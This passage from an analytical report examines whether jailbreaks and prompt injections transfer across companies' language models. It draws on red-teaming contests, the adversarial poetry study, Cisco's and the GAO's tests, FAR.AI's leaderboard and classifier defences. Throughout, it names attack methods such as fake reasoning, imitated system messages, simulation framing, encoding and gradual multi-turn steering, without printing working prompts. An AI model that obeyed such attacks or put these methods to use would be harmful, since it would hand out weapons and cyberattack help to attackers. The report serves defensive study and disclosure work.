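Attacks that had succeeded against Opus worked on every other model at least 44% of the time, while attacks that had succeeded against Qwen almost never worked on Opus. The organisers infer that an attack that overcomes strong safety training exploits a more fundamental weakness in how models follow instructions, and that attacks on weaker models often rely on simpler tricks. Dziemian goes further and writes that an attacker who cracks the most robust model will "likely crack everything".

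The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped to analyse the data, is more careful. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* confirms that attacks on robust models were particularly likely to work on less robust ones, but says only that some widely successful attacks "potentially" exploit weaknesses that the models share.

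### How much of the asymmetry comes from the targets

Most of the difference between the two directions has a simpler explanation, which is that Qwen is easy to break and Opus is hard to break, as in the earlier example with models A and B. If it made no difference where an attack came from, attacks from Opus would work on Qwen about 53% of the time and attacks from Qwen would work on Opus about 2.5% of the time, a twentyfold difference, because those are the two targets' averages.

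At the 1.2% rate calculated above, we would expect about three of Qwen's 276 attacks to work on Opus. None did, or perhaps one if the organisers rounded the percentage down. A shortfall of two or three attacks is too small to show that attacks on weak models are of a different kind.

A better test is to hold the target fixed and compare attacks from different source models, and the source does seem to matter. On Sonnet 4.5, attacks from Opus worked at least 44% of the time, while attacks from Qwen worked 1% of the time. Attacks from Opus also worked at least 44% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model that nobody had attacked during the contest, compared with 16% for the full set of attacks. So the high rate on Sonnet may not be only because Opus and Sonnet are both Anthropic models.

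With only 44 attacks, a measured rate of 44% could reflect a true rate from about 30% to 59%, though even 30% is well above Gemini 3 Pro's average. The uncertainty is greater if one person wrote several similar attacks. Four of the targets couldn't process images, so their figures may rest on fewer than 44 attacks. The advantage is smaller on the weakest targets, where the average attack already succeeds often. On Qwen, attacks from Opus could have succeeded at most about one and a half times as often as the average attack.

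Family resemblance is also visible in the results for Opus as a target. Sonnet's attacks worked on it more than 10% of the time, and those from GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 between 1% and 5%. The GPT models were also among the harder ones to break, so the greater success of Sonnet's attacks probably isn't just a matter of Sonnet's robustness. (The section on shared data and shared safety methods discusses why related models might fail alike.)

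### Why attacks from robust models might transfer better

The simplest explanation is that some attacks are stronger than others. Weak attacks break only weak models, so an attack that breaks Opus will probably break weaker models too. Even this would be a substantial finding, because if each company's model had its own unrelated weaknesses, an attack's success on Opus would not help predict its success on Gemini 3 Pro.

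But the attacks from Opus also came from a different mix of scenarios. Participants broke Opus in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the organisers' final results. They must have broken Qwen in at least 31, since its 276 attacks include no more than nine from each scenario. The 13 scenarios in which Opus failed may be easier for attackers on every model.

Suppose that on some other model, any attack works 60% of the time in those 13 scenarios and 20% of the time in the other 24. If each scenario had the same number of attacks, the whole set would average 34%. Attacks from Opus would succeed 60% of the time, even though they were no better than other attacks on the same scenarios.

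Attack success rates seem to differ widely between scenarios. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from another Gray Swan benchmark, on which a single strong attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time, and at least one of a hundred attempts succeeded 63% of the time. If every attempt had had the same independent chance, the second figure would have been about 99%, so evidently almost no attack works on some of the benchmark's test cases.

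The Agent Red Teaming challenge's organisers sampled attacks more evenly across models and scenarios. Five attacks for each of 22 models in each of 44 scenarios would make 4,840, and they kept 4,700, so nearly every model must have contributed close to five attacks in nearly every scenario. Attacks on the more robust models still transferred better, so the choice of scenarios can't fully explain their advantage in that contest. Comparing attacks within each scenario in the Arena would show how much of the advantage remains there.

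Participants in both contests may also have reused their attacks, which is a second problem. They could choose any of the anonymised models, so anyone who found an attack on a weak model could immediately try it on the others. An attack's recorded source is the model on which the recorded success happened, which isn't necessarily the model on which the participant developed it. Some of the 44 attacks from Opus may have already worked on several other models before anyone tried them on Opus, in which case their wide transfer afterwards would be partly due to how participants chose them.

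The Arena's results suggest that participants often reused attacks. Several models' success counts rose more steeply partway through the contest, and the organisers think this may be because participants had found an effective approach and were reapplying it. The 50 most active participants made about 88% of the attempts, so a few people's habits could affect the whole table. The order in which each participant attacked the models would show how often they reused attacks.

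Many attacks also failed when the organisers replayed them on their source, the model they had first succeeded against. Replays on the Claude and GPT models succeeded at least half the time, as did replays on several weaker models. Each attack was tried only once per target, so some of the failed transfers are probably due to chance. An attack can even succeed more often on a much weaker target than on its source. For example, one that works on Opus half the time might work on Qwen nearly every time.

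Even if strong attacks work across companies, they don't necessarily exploit one fundamental weakness. The organisers sorted the tactics into 27 strategies, such as faking the model's own reasoning or imitating a system message, and found that the average attempt used about four. An attack that combines a fake error message with a false claim of authority might work on Opus because of the error message and on Gemini because of the claim of authority. To find out why it worked on each, researchers would have to remove one element at a time and test each version on both models.

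The most successful strategies seem to overlap partly between model families. Fake reasoning was among the most successful against Claude, GPT and open-weight models alike. Claude and GPT models were also particularly susceptible to fake formatting that seems to close one part of the conversation and open another, while open-weight models had other weaknesses.

Dziemian's claim that breaking the strongest model probably means breaking everything is too strong for any single attack, because an attack that works 44% of the time on a target will probably fail there. The claim is more plausible for an attacker who can try several such attacks.

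### Groups of near-identical attacks

The organisers also looked for attacks that worked widely with only small changes. They converted each successful attack into a list of numbers representing its meaning, linked attacks whose lists were very similar, and kept groups that covered at least three scenarios. The largest of the five resulting groups contained 63 attacks that presented the situation as a simulation with a control panel. Together, they succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against 9 of the 13 models.

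This is good evidence that nearly the same wording can break models from several companies. But the 63 successes cover at most a third of the 189 combinations of the nine models and 21 scenarios. The group also leaves out the template's failures, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate.

Across the whole contest, attempts that used a simulation, game or fiction succeeded 3.7% of the time, only slightly more than the roughly 3.2% for all attempts. Fictional framing in general was therefore not especially effective, and this template may have succeeded because of other details of its wording.

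A single participant wrote all 63 attacks. Three of the other groups also came from one person each, and only the group with the fewest scenarios (19 attacks across three scenarios) had several contributors. The groups' coverage therefore depends partly on how persistently the people who wrote them tried them on different models. Dziemian calls the largest group evidence of a structural weakness in how language models process instructions. This hypothesis is reasonable because the template worked by making planted text look like privileged commands, but the number of successes alone doesn't establish it.

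Outside researchers can't easily check these conclusions. Gray Swan released the scenarios, the judging system and 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen. It chose those 95 because they hadn't transferred to any closed model, which made them safer to publish. Anyone who tests them on the same closed models should expect almost no transfer, but only because of this selection. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI have the full dataset.

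### Later benchmarks

Gray Swan planned to update the Arena every quarter with new contests. By July 2026, Anthropic was reporting results from a newer benchmark that it had developed with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI. According to TechFeed, a Japanese news digest, the benchmark contains 1,130 broadly applicable attacks in 28 scenarios. It replaced the benchmark from the Agent Red Teaming challenge because Claude models had resisted nearly all the attacks in the old one.

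Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from Anthropic's own report on Claude Opus 5. Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time on Opus 5 and 16.5% on Meta's Muse Spark. On three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, they succeeded 20.0% (Sol), 30.4% (Terra) and 43.9% (Luna) of the time. A single attempt on Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time.

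Attacks from a common collection therefore still break recent models from at least three companies, though they break some much less often than others. The published rates are broken down only by target model, so they don't show whether an attack found on one company's model worked on another's, or whether attacks found on robust models still have an advantage.

The comparison between companies also needs some caution, partly because Anthropic proposed the original Arena and published these results about its own model. Gray Swan gives each participating developer the attacks on that developer's models and on open-weight models to train defences against. For Anthropic, that would include the attacks on Opus 4.5, which had transferred most widely. Opus 5 may therefore have had unusually relevant training, and we can't infer from its low rate how it would respond to an entirely new kind of attack.

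OpenAI has tested whether such training also protects against unfamiliar attacks. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company trained against its own models, and compares it with human attackers on the Arena's scenarios. The researchers held back from training entire scenarios and classes of attack that had previously succeeded, and robustness to these still rose above 50%. This improvement can't come from recognising particular texts, unlike GPT-3.5's resistance to DAN in late 2023, which small changes of wording partly undid. An old attack may therefore fail on a new model even if the model's developer has never seen it.

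## One technique tried on many providers' models

The best-known claims that a jailbreak works on "every" AI model come from people who devised one technique and tried it on many companies' products. Some sent every model the same text, which tests whether a prompt transfers, while others adapted their wording to each model. They also differ in how much they publish, so some results are much easier to check than others.

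### Harmful requests written as poems

For *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) wrote 20 poems in English and Italian. Each poem described a harmful task through metaphor and ended with an explicit instruction. The tasks involved weapons, hacking, manipulation, and AI systems escaping human control. The researchers sent each poem once, unchanged, to 25 models from nine companies. The poems succeeded 62% of the time.

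A larger experiment used 1,200 harmful requests from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. DeepSeek-R1 rewrote each request as verse, using five of the hand-written poems as examples of style. Every model then received both the prose and verse versions.

| Company (models tested) | 20 hand-written poems, average ASR | Range across models | 1,200 requests in prose, ASR | Same requests in machine-written verse, ASR |
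|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (3) | 92% | 85–95% | 9.9% | 72.0% |
| Google (3) | 88% | 75–100% | 8.9% | 65.8% |
| Mistral (3) | 87% | 80–95% | 21.9% | 70.7% |
| Alibaba (2) | 80% | 70–90% | 6.3% | 62.2% |
| Moonshot AI (2) | 75% | 75% | 6.1% | 52.2% |
| Meta (2) | 70% | 70% | 8.3% | 46.5% |
| xAI (2) | 40% | 35–45% | 11.9% | 35.0% |
| Anthropic (3) | 30% | 10–45% | 2.1% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI (5) | 26% | 0–65% | 1.8% | 8.7% |

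(The paper's text sometimes disagrees with its own tables. It says that the poems succeeded 45% to 55% of the time on Claude models, for example, while the table of results lists 10% to 45%. The figures here come from the tables.)

The results for individual poems are the best evidence of transfer. The least successful poem worked on six of the 25 models, and the two most successful each worked on 21. No poem worked on GPT-5 nano, so each of those two failed on only three other models and must have worked on at least one model from at least eight of the nine companies.

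However, the study has no source model, so it can't give a meaningful transfer rate. Treating Gemini 2.5 Pro as the source wouldn't help. All 20 poems worked on it, so the transfer rate to any other model would equal that model's own ASR, such as 95% for DeepSeek V3.2 and 10% for GPT-5, and the ratio to chance would always be exactly 1. The paper also calls the poems its "top 20". If the researchers picked them from a larger set because those poems had already worked on some of these models, the success rates would overstate how well poems work in general.

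### Whether the verse made the difference

The larger experiment also tested the same requests without the jailbreak, a control that many jailbreak studies lack. On average, the models complied with 8.1% of the requests in prose and 43.1% in verse, about a fivefold increase. The rate rose on 24 of the 25 models and fell on the other, Claude Haiku 4.5, from 2.3% to 0.6%. According to the paper's abstract, verse raised success rates by up to 18 times, but that figure describes only the most extreme case, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max.

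The paper doesn't report how the models responded to prose versions of the 20 hand-written poems, so the same comparison isn't possible for them. This matters most for the more robust models. The hand-written poems succeeded 35% of the time on Claude Opus 4.1 and 50% on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, while the machine-written verse succeeded only 5% and 9% of the time. A human poet may be much better than DeepSeek-R1 at getting past strong safety training, or these models may have been more likely to answer those 20 requests even in prose.

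Even in the larger experiment, the verse may not have been why the requests succeeded. Rewriting a request as a poem also replaces blunt words with imagery and puts the task inside a story. Bisconti and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate the effects of metre, metaphor and narrative. Testing prose versions with the same imagery would have helped separate them.

Smaller models sometimes resisted the poems better. The poems succeeded 10% of the time on GPT-5, 5% on GPT-5 mini and never on GPT-5 nano. One of the researchers' explanations is that small models can't interpret the metaphors. But the pattern isn't consistent, since the poems worked more often on gpt-oss-20b (65%) than on the larger gpt-oss-120b (50%).

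Three open-weight models judged the answers by majority vote, and all three were also among the 25 models under test. Five people labelled a sample of 600 answers, and Bisconti and colleagues describe their agreement with the judges as strong. The criteria were broad, however, and an answer counted as unsafe if it went along with a harmful request, even if it contained no usable instructions. The researchers say their success rates are probably a lower bound, but they also cite evidence that model judges tend to label too many answers as harmful, which would make the rates too high.

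The researchers withheld the study's poems for safety and printed a harmless imitation about a baker. Others can follow the described procedure for turning requests into verse, but they can't reproduce it exactly without the five example poems. *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025), a follow-up on verse in Portuguese, notes that the original study was a preprint that had not yet been peer reviewed.

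Jailbreaks other than poetry also weaken many companies' models. MLCommons tested 39 models with its own set of jailbreaks, and all of them scored worse under attack than on the ordinary safety test. The poetry study adds evidence that a single text written by a person can jailbreak most models without being tuned to any one of them.

### Claims that one prompt breaks every model

HiddenLayer, a security company, announced in April 2025 that a single prompt template could get past the safeguards of all the major models. Its technique, Policy Puppetry, makes a request look like a file that sets the model's rules, and combines this with role play. HiddenLayer published example prompts that others could try. It listed the models on which the template had worked but did not report how often it worked, and it adjusted the template slightly for some models.

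In the same month, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which coordinates reports of software vulnerabilities, published a notice about two other jailbreaks that affected several companies' chatbots. One set up a fictional scenario inside another, and the other asked the chatbot how it should not answer a request and then built on the reply. According to the notice, both worked on different chatbots with almost the same wording. That is close to a claim of transfer, but the notice includes no success rates and no test of the requests without the jailbreaks, so it is hard to say how strong the effect was.

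In July 2026, the jailbreaker known as Pliny said he had a technique that worked on all leading models, but he withheld it. He may have meant a single text that worked on every model, or a general approach that a skilled person could adapt to each one. Outsiders can't tell which he meant, or whether the claim is true, until someone else tests the technique.

Some attacks have worked on some leading models but not on others. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that researchers tried the same attacks on four frontier models and found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks on two of them and none on the other two. Success on two leading models is therefore weak evidence of success on all of them, though this doesn't disprove Pliny's claim, since his technique may not have been among the attacks.

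Tests by the American broadcaster NBC News in October 2025 found large differences even among one company's models. According to Mediafax's *NBC News*, a Romanian account of the tests, a jailbreak got dangerous answers from OpenAI's two open-weight models 97% of the time and from o4-mini and GPT-5 mini in almost half of cases. GPT-5 refused in all 20 tests. Claude, Gemini and Grok also refused. If NBC News used the same jailbreak on them, the jailbreak transferred between several OpenAI models but not to the company's best model or to its competitors' models.

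### Cisco's multi-turn conversations

Cisco, the networking and security company, tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, xAI and others in 2026. Its testers held conversations with the models instead of sending single prompts. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the testers adopted personas, gave misleading context and reframed requests that the model had refused. No model was completely resistant. Grok became much more vulnerable when its reasoning mode was on, so a model's result may depend on a setting the user can change.

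*No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test in which Cisco's researchers gradually steered ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini around their restrictions and obtained information about biological weapons within five turns. The highest success rate was 88%.

Kumari, in *Explained*, describes an earlier example of this gradual steering, called Crescendo, which Microsoft researchers published in 2024. The technique starts with harmless questions and moves towards a forbidden topic in fewer than ten exchanges.

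A tester who reframes a request after a refusal is responding to the model that refused. If Claude refuses because of one detail and Gemini because of another, the two conversations will differ. Like PAIR's successes, Cisco's results therefore suggest that the same technique works on many companies' models, but not that the same wording does. To test whether the conversations transfer, Cisco would have to replay the successful ones on the other models, as Gray Swan did with its competition attacks.

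### The US government's test of four chatbots

In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested whether ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok would help plan an attack. It chose two scenarios, a bombing and an attack on the electrical grid, and randomly assigned two chatbots to each. It released its report on November 18.

All four chatbots initially refused some requests. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026), the investigators got around the refusals with role play, encoded requests, false claims of a legitimate purpose, and sequences of small, innocent-looking steps. They obtained usable information from every chatbot in under 12 hours of testing.

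The GAO withheld its prompts and didn't reveal which chatbot gave which answers, so outsiders can't check whether any chatbots received the same wording. The investigators probably didn't replay one fixed script on all four, because two of the chatbots had a different task from the other two, and a sequence of small steps normally depends on the model's replies. The test is evidence that familiar classes of technique still worked on four companies' products, but it can't show that the same prompt worked on more than one of them.

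The test was also very small, with one trial per model, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). The GAO agreed with Anthropic that this was too few trials for statistical significance and that the results didn't support comparisons between the chatbots, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). Still, if each chatbot had a 50% chance of resisting for 12 hours, all four would fail only one time in sixteen. The result suggests that a persistent tester can often get past the safeguards in half a day, which is a much weaker claim than saying a copied prompt works immediately.

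The companies also disputed how much the chatbots had contributed. The investigators put the plans together from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience. Anthropic questioned whether the answers gave an attacker any advantage over an ordinary internet search, and the GAO said measuring this was outside the investigation's scope.

OpenAI later ran something closer to a transfer test. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that the company replayed the requests behind 325 of the responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra model, which generally refused more often or gave safer alternatives. Nobody outside OpenAI verified this. The replay may also underestimate what an attacker could do, because the investigators wrote many of those requests for the older model, and a person talking to Astra could change course after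 each refusal.

### Whom to tell when several companies are affected

In practice, it is difficult to report a jailbreak that works on four companies' models to all four of them, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) explain in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Both work on AI safety, and Gleave heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers.

They write that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both pay for jailbreaks that produce information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But researchers must first be admitted to a company's programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers all findings. The agreements don't clearly allow a researcher who has reported a jailbreak to one company to tell another company that it also works on its models.

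Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. SpaceXAI takes reports about its models by email. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed the company a report of a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the jailbreak had produced guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google relies on feedback buttons and forms in its products. It argues that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work, for which a disclosure programme isn't the right solution. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

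Anthropic has a more open programme for jailbreaks that get cyberattack assistance from Claude Fable 5. Anyone can submit one without signing a non-disclosure agreement, and may report the same jailbreak to other companies. The programme doesn't pay submitters or cover other kinds of harm.

Companies can also warn each other. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* describes a March 2025 agreement under which the industry group's members share information about vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks. The group's later *Progress Update* says that members have done so successfully. But according to congressional testimony by its executive director, Meserole (2026), the Forum had only six members in June 2026: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A warning shared only among members would therefore not reach five of the nine companies in the poetry study, including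 DeepSeek, whose models had the highest average attack success rate.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would notify all affected companies at the same time, give them a limited period to fix the problem, and then let the finder publish. CERT/CC has done this for ordinary software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI vulnerabilities into CERT/CC's process, but companies don't have to respond.

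### Whether severity scores count the models affected

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published the first version of a framework for rating jailbreaks. It covers only jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks, and the Forum is taking comments until December 21. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four scores, each from zero to three:

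- **Capability gain:** how much the jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools and models already allow.
- **Capability scope:** how many kinds of cyberattack task it works for.
- **Ease of deployment:** how little skill and effort an attacker needs to use it.
- **Ease of discovery:** how easily an attacker can find it.

None of the four takes into account how many models or companies a jailbreak affects. "Scope" means breadth across tasks on a jailbroken model, which is universality rather than transfer. A jailbreak that works on one company's model could therefore get the same rating as one that works on six companies' models. Other companies' models matter mainly as part of the baseline for capability gain, which is scored zero if an attacker could already get equally good help elsewhere.

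Anthropic had published a similar draft scale in July. It also has four parts, and one is called "universality", but again this means the number of different offensive tasks the technique works for.

0DIN, which runs a bug-bounty programme for AI models, does include breadth across companies. The worked example in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* uses this formula:

score = 10 × (0.25 × V + 0.15 × M + 0.3 × R + 0.3 × F)

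V is the share of tested vendors affected, M is the share of models affected, R is the share of subjects to which the attacker can adapt the jailbreak, and F is the average quality of the answers. A jailbreak that affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, works for two of three subjects and has an average quality of 80% scores 6.95. If it affected only one vendor and one model, with everything else unchanged, it would score 5.05.

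The Forum's narrower definition makes sense for a company deciding which of its own problems to fix first, because a jailbreak that fails on a competitor's model is just as dangerous on the company's own. A clearinghouse that had to decide whom to warn would need to test the jailbreak on different companies' models to find out how many companies it affects.

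## Open-weight models, closed models and the filters around them

An open-weight model usually runs alone, while a commercial chatbot is a service in which the model is only one part. So if a jailbreak works on an open-weight model but fails on a commercial chatbot, the chatbot's model is not necessarily more robust.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers on Sol and Terra, two of the three GPT-5.6 models, that monitor the model's activations (the numbers it computes while working) and can stop an unsafe answer partway through. Other software scans certain conversations and blocks unsafe output, and another system checks for suspicious patterns across many conversations. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6 gets better at cybersecurity* (2026) adds that OpenAI may hold back a high-risk answer until a more capable model has reviewed it.

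A provider can also suspend an account or change its service without notice. OpenAI probably made such a change in late 2023, when old jailbreaks stopped working on GPT-3.5. An attacker who tries hundreds of variations on a closed service also leaves the provider a record of each attempt.

None of this applies to a model on the attacker's own computer. The attacker can also manipulate the model directly, for example by writing the first words of its answer or by training it to stop refusing, and then hardly needs a clever prompt. Safety researchers take advantage of this too. The non-profit FAR.AI used a jailbroken copy of the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro to produce harmful requests and sample answers for a benchmark. It also used open-weight models to rate the requests, because proprietary ones often refused.

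When a jailbreak fails to transfer to a closed service, a filter may therefore have blocked it, as probably happened with Bard and Bing Chat in 2023. Outsiders can rarely test a closed model without its filters, but OpenAI runs multi-turn jailbreaks from its own red-teaming against its unfiltered models, and found that GPT-5.6 Sol resisted them about as well as GPT-5.5. The company also says that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. Together, these statements suggest that most of the recent tightening was in the safeguards around the model rather than in the model itself. The evidence is weak, since OpenAI calls the jailbreak results "directional" and the two statements are about different things.

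### The AI Security Leaderboard

FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, launched on July 29, 2026, compares how well four closed services withstand the same attacks. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *AI Security Leaderboard*.

Timm and colleagues started with 67 components, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three can carry a harmful request by themselves, for example by presenting it as a gap to fill in a fictional technical manual. Of the rest, which modify an attack, 21 are additions such as personas and false claims of authority, 17 encode the request or turn it into an image, and 6 are fixed follow-up messages. The researchers rewrote public prompts rather than copying them because they expected providers to have blocked the well-known texts.

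These components fit together in more than 100 million ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer designed another 500. Each combination is in effect a template. Every model received the same 1,500, and nobody adjusted them in response to a model's replies.

The requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. A template first had to succeed on at least 4 of 8 requests in a domain, then on at least 12 of 24 new ones, and finally on at least 75% of the domain's full set of 72. The researchers called a template universal if it passed all three rounds in at least one domain.

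| Model | Universal among 1,000 random templates | Universal among 500 expert templates | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

They found no universal jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 either.

The expert's templates were about 12 times as likely as random ones to be universal on Grok, and about 26 times as likely on Gemini. They also worked in three or more domains much more often than random ones. The expert seems to have done this mainly by choosing components that tend to work and leaving out the useless ones. Random and expert templates tended to do best on the same combinations of model and domain (rank correlation 0.93 across ten combinations), so the expert was probably exploiting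 the same weaknesses more efficiently.

FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), reports 448 "distinct" universal jailbreaks for Grok, combining the random and expert results. The texts differ, but they all draw on the same 67 components, so the researchers discount near-duplicates in their cost estimate.

As a control, the researchers sent each of the 360 requests ten times without a jailbreak and counted a request as answered if any attempt succeeded. Grok answered 15 requests, Gemini and Sol one each, and Fable none, so repetition alone can't explain the results. The researchers ran Grok and Gemini at high reasoning throughout, but Fable and Sol at medium in the first round. They expect more reasoning to make a model harder to jailbreak, which would have favoured Grok and Gemini, although Cisco found the opposite for Grok.

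Compared with human labels on 600 responses, the automated judge missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks and counted 2.3% of failed ones as successes. If it missed the same share when judging the strongest templates, a template would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach a reported 75%, so the table probably omits some strong jailbreaks of Grok and Gemini. Missed successes are less likely to explain the zeros, because people who read 200 responses from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 found no successful jailbreaks.

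The judge didn't check whether the answers were accurate. Timm and colleagues argue that this matters little because the jailbreak tax disappears as models improve. They cite Zhu and colleagues, whose study of Claude models doesn't support so strong a claim.

### Which templates worked on two companies' models

The leaderboard is also a useful transfer test, because every template was tried on every model and the failures were recorded. The researchers discuss transfer only for individual components. Some components raised success rates on both Grok and Gemini in every domain, while others helped only on one model or in one domain.

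Of the expert's 500 templates, 385 were universal on Grok and 231 on Gemini. These add up to 616, so at least 116 templates must have been universal on both. That is at least half of those universal on Gemini, though the domain may have differed between the two models. This is solid evidence that a fixed text can work on two companies' current models without being tuned to either.

Even if success on one model were unrelated to success on the other, about 178 templates would have been universal on both, because Grok is so easy to break. The overlap would therefore suggest a shared weakness only if it exceeded that number, and FAR.AI hasn't published the actual overlap.

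None of the 448 templates that were universal on Grok was universal on Fable 5 or Sol. According to the press release, an attacker refused by one company can therefore switch to another.

### How much the filters explain

Timm and colleagues also recorded how often each service rejected a plain request before the model wrote anything. The table below shows the average rejection rate across their two equally large sets of requests, and the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search.

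| Domain | Fable 5, rejected | Sol, rejected | Gemini 3.1 Pro, rejected | Gemini 3.1 Pro, cost | Grok 4.5, rejected | Grok 4.5, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 100% | 1% | 1% | $307 | 39% | $102 |
| Biological | 100% | 90% | 99% | none found | 82% | none found |
| Radiological and nuclear | 100% | 11% | 0% | $393 | 6% | $136 |
| Explosives | 100% | 8% | 0% | $316 | 0% | $164 |
| Cyber | 100% | 88% | 0% | $581 | 0% | $206 |

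Anthropic's service rejected every plain request on every try, before Fable 5 itself could respond. The jailbreak templates disguise the request, so some may have passed this first check and then failed against the model or a later filter. But the results don't show how robust Fable 5 would be without the filters, and a jailbreak that failed here might work well on the model alone.

Random search failed on Grok and Gemini only in biology, which is also the only domain where either service rejected most plain requests. The most likely explanation is that both companies put their strongest filters there. Weaker filtering seems to have helped much less, since Grok's service rejected 39% of plain chemistry requests but was still easiest to break in that domain.

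The judge's errors could also be responsible. It missed a third of real successes in biology, so even a template that worked on every biological request would score only about 67% on average, below the threshold. However, ten of the expert's templates passed in biology on Grok 4.3, and none did on Grok 4.5. The judge's errors don't easily explain that drop, so SpaceXAI probably improved the model or its filters.

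Sol's results are harder to interpret. In chemistry, explosives, and radiological and nuclear topics, its service let most plain requests through to the model, but still no template was universal. Either the model refused or a classifier cut off the answer during generation. The results would look much the same in both cases, but only refusals by the model would show that the model itself is robust.

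### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has used filters called Constitutional Classifiers since it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model generates examples of each kind, and Anthropic trains classifiers on those examples to recognise forbidden material in users' messages and Claude's replies. The company can cover a new topic by changing the list and generating new examples.

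The 2026 successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, also uses the model's internal activations. Timm and colleagues recommend activation monitors because they can be harder to evade than text-only filters. For example, a cipher can hide a request from a text filter, but the model still has to decode the request before it can answer, and a monitor may detect that.

Such filters can make transfer look much weaker than it is. Suppose a jailbreak gets both an open-weight model and a closed one to comply 80% of the time, but the closed model's filter blocks 95% of the harmful answers. The attack will then succeed on the closed service only 4% of the time. An experimenter might conclude that the jailbreak barely transfers, although the two models are equally vulnerable.

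The same prompt also has to get past the filter and make the model comply, and these requirements may conflict. Elaborate framing that makes the model comply may be what the filter was trained to detect, while a disguise that gets past the filter may make the request too unclear for the model to follow.

Attackers still get past these filters. Boundary Point Jailbreaking did so with an automated attack that repeatedly queries its target. FAR.AI excluded attacks of this kind because they cost too much to run on thousands of templates.

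### The UK AI Security Institute's jailbreaks

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for several leading developers, has jailbroken two of the models on which FAR.AI found nothing. *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, an article by the security vendor Penligent, relays the results from OpenAI's system card. The Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattack requests in every round of testing before the launch of GPT-5.6, some of them within hours. The jailbreaks kept working through long tasks in which the model used tools to find vulnerabilities and develop exploits, and they didn't seem to reduce the model's performance.

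According to The Decoder, the Institute had also developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which took six hours and worked on all malicious cyber requests.

These findings are compatible with FAR.AI's zeros, mainly because FAR.AI fixed all its attacks in advance, whereas a human tester can read a refusal, guess what triggered it and try something else. Timm and colleagues themselves say that fixed attacks tend to stop making progress against the most robust models, where adaptive attacks can be particularly effective.

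A sample of 1,000 random templates also rules out little. If 3 in every 1,000 combinations were universal, a sample of that size would still contain none of them about 5% of the time. At that rate, 100 million combinations would include 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The expert's 500 templates failed too, which makes such a high number less plausible, but there could easily be some universal jailbreaks.

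The $14,200 figure has the same limitation. It is a lower bound on what an attacker would spend searching at random with FAR.AI's tools, and six hours of a specialist's time would probably cost less.

The Institute may also have had much better access than FAR.AI, which used the ordinary developer interface. OpenAI says that for earlier tests of its biological safeguards it provided unreleased prototypes, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, internal policy guidance, and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off some protections so that testers could probe the others separately. A tester with this access can defeat one layer at a time and then combine the solutions. If the Institute had similar access to GPT-5.6, an outsider would probably need much longer than a few hours to find the same jailbreaks.

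OpenAI says it reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks that the Institute reported. FAR.AI presumably tested Sol after those fixes, because OpenAI published the system card on July 9 and FAR.AI ran its tests in the week of July 13.

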